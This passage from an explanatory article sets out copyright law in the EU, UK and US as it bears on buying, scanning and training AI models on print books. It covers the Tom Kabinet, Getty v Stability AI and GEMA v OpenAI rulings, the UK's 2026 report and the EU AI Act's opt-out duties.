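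The court has been more permissive about lending. In *Vereniging Openbare Bibliotheken v. Stichting Leenrecht* (*VOB*, 2016), it held that public lending can include e-books if only one reader at a time has the copy and the file stops working when the loan ends. This resembles controlled digital lending, which American judges rejected, except that European authors are paid for the loans. The case concerned e-books, however, and member states may require that the publisher first put the digital copy into circulation in the EU. A library's own scan would fail that requirement.

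Tom Kabinet, a Dutch company, sold second-hand e-books through a "reading club". In 2019 the EU Court of Justice ruled that supplying a permanent download is communication to the public, a right that the copyright holder keeps after the first sale. It reasoned that digital copies don't wear out, so a used one is a perfect substitute for a new one. Judge Leval had made much the same point about ReDigi's music files. A developer that sold its scans to another laboratory could not rely on the first-sale rule in Europe or in New York.

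### The United Kingdom

From October 2014, Britain let individuals, but not companies, copy works they had bought for their own private use, for example by scanning a paperback to read on a tablet. Music industry groups challenged the rule, and the High Court quashed it in 2015 because the government lacked the evidence to show that authors needed no compensation. Since then, scanning a whole novel for convenience has generally infringed copyright in Britain.

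The UK's text and data mining exception, section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, applies only to non-commercial research. The researcher needs lawful access to the work, and may not pass the copy to anyone else or use it for another purpose without permission. A contract can't take this right away. A university team could probably buy and scan 500 novels to study their vocabulary, but it couldn't give the files to a company to train a product on without permission.

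The UK government consulted on four options for UK copyright law from December 2024 to February 2025: doing nothing, strengthening copyright, a broad mining exception, and a broad exception with an opt-out, which it preferred. The consultation drew 11,520 responses, according to Wilkins (2026), *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*. In its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), the government no longer favoured the opt-out. It will leave the law alone for now while it gathers evidence, and may still consider a narrower exception for certain uses, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI and copyright*. The House of Lords had called for a licensing-first approach with no commercial exception, according to HSF Kramer's *UK government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed*.

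Lawyers differ on how clear the resulting position is. Faegre Drinker (2026) advises that unlicensed copying during training infringes unless a statutory exception applies, while DLA Piper (2026) notes that the report doesn't resolve whether and how training infringes. The disagreement matters less for print books, because a complete scan of a novel is a copy regardless of what happens inside a model, and a commercial developer that makes one in Britain has no obvious exception.

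### Does a trained model contain copies?

Courts in London and Munich gave opposite answers, within a week of each other, on whether an AI model can itself be an infringing copy of the works it was trained on. On 4 November 2025 the High Court in London ruled on Getty Images' claim against Stability AI, whose image generator was trained on Getty's photographs. Getty had dropped its claim over the training itself for lack of evidence that it took place in Britain. It argued instead that Stability AI was importing an infringing copy in the form of the model. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument because the model did not store any of the photographs. She gave Getty permission to appeal.

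On 11 November the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs in response to simple requests. The court found that the lyrics were fixed in the model's parameters, which made the model itself a reproduction. It held that the text and data mining exception covers copies made for analysis, but not text that a model has memorised. OpenAI could still appeal.

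The GEMA and Getty rulings differ partly because of the evidence. GEMA could show long recognisable passages, but Getty couldn't show that the model stored its pictures. The Harry Potter text that researchers extracted from a Claude model is the kind of proof that persuaded the Munich judges. Judges would have little such evidence for an obscure novel that no model can recite.

### Bought in Britain, scanned in Ohio, sold in France

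Each country's copyright law generally governs what happens on its own territory. If an American developer buys 100,000 used paperbacks from British dealers, ships them to Ohio, scans and pulps them, trains a model there and sells subscriptions in France, US law would generally govern the scanning and training, and French law would govern what the developer does in France.

Buying the books involves no copying, so the authors have no claim under British law. After *Kirtsaeng*, they can't block the books from being imported into the United States either.

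The scanning in Ohio falls under American law, even for British novels. If the developer meets the conditions of the Bartz order, it can argue fair use. A British author whose book is not an American work may sue there without registering the copyright, though not for statutory damages. At 300 grams each, the books weigh 30 tonnes, so the company might be tempted to scan them before shipping. That would be a mistake in Britain:

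| Place of scanning | Scans kept as a staff library | Scans made only for commercial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Fair use, on Alsup's reasoning | Probably fair use, if the training is |
| Japan | Probably infringes | Probably lawful under Article 30-4 |
| European Union | Probably infringes | Probably lawful without an opt-out, if the company deletes the files afterwards |
| United Kingdom | Infringes | Infringes |

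Training in Ohio also falls under American law. If the company sent the files to a data centre in Dublin and trained there, it would make new copies in Ireland and need the Article 4 exception. It would then have to look for opt-out notices, and could search the scanned copyright pages for them unless its cleaning software had removed those pages.

For a company that lawfully scans books in Ohio to train a model, selling the model in France is the hardest step. Under the Munich court's reasoning, storing the model on European servers makes a copy there of every book it has memorised, and the lawful scanning in Ohio is no defence. Keeping the model on American servers avoids that copy, but French customers could still receive passages from a novel, and its author could sue in France over them.

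Szpunar considers, among the hypothetical questions, whether EU law can also apply to the training in Ohio. *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement*, a post on the copyright law blog The IPKat, discusses a separate case in which another adviser seemed to think it enough that material is accessible in a country, even if nobody has aimed it at people there. The post suggests that this approach could make it easier to enforce copyright against models trained outside the EU. The approach would add little against this developer, which clearly targets France by selling subscriptions there.

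The EU's AI Act may fill part of the gap. As Yamada explains, providers of general-purpose models must have a policy for complying with opt-outs and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content. According to the Act's preamble, the policy should apply wherever the training took place. So if the developer trained on 5,000 of the paperbacks that carried opt-out notices, it could have a fair use defence in Ohio and still face enforcement by a European regulator.
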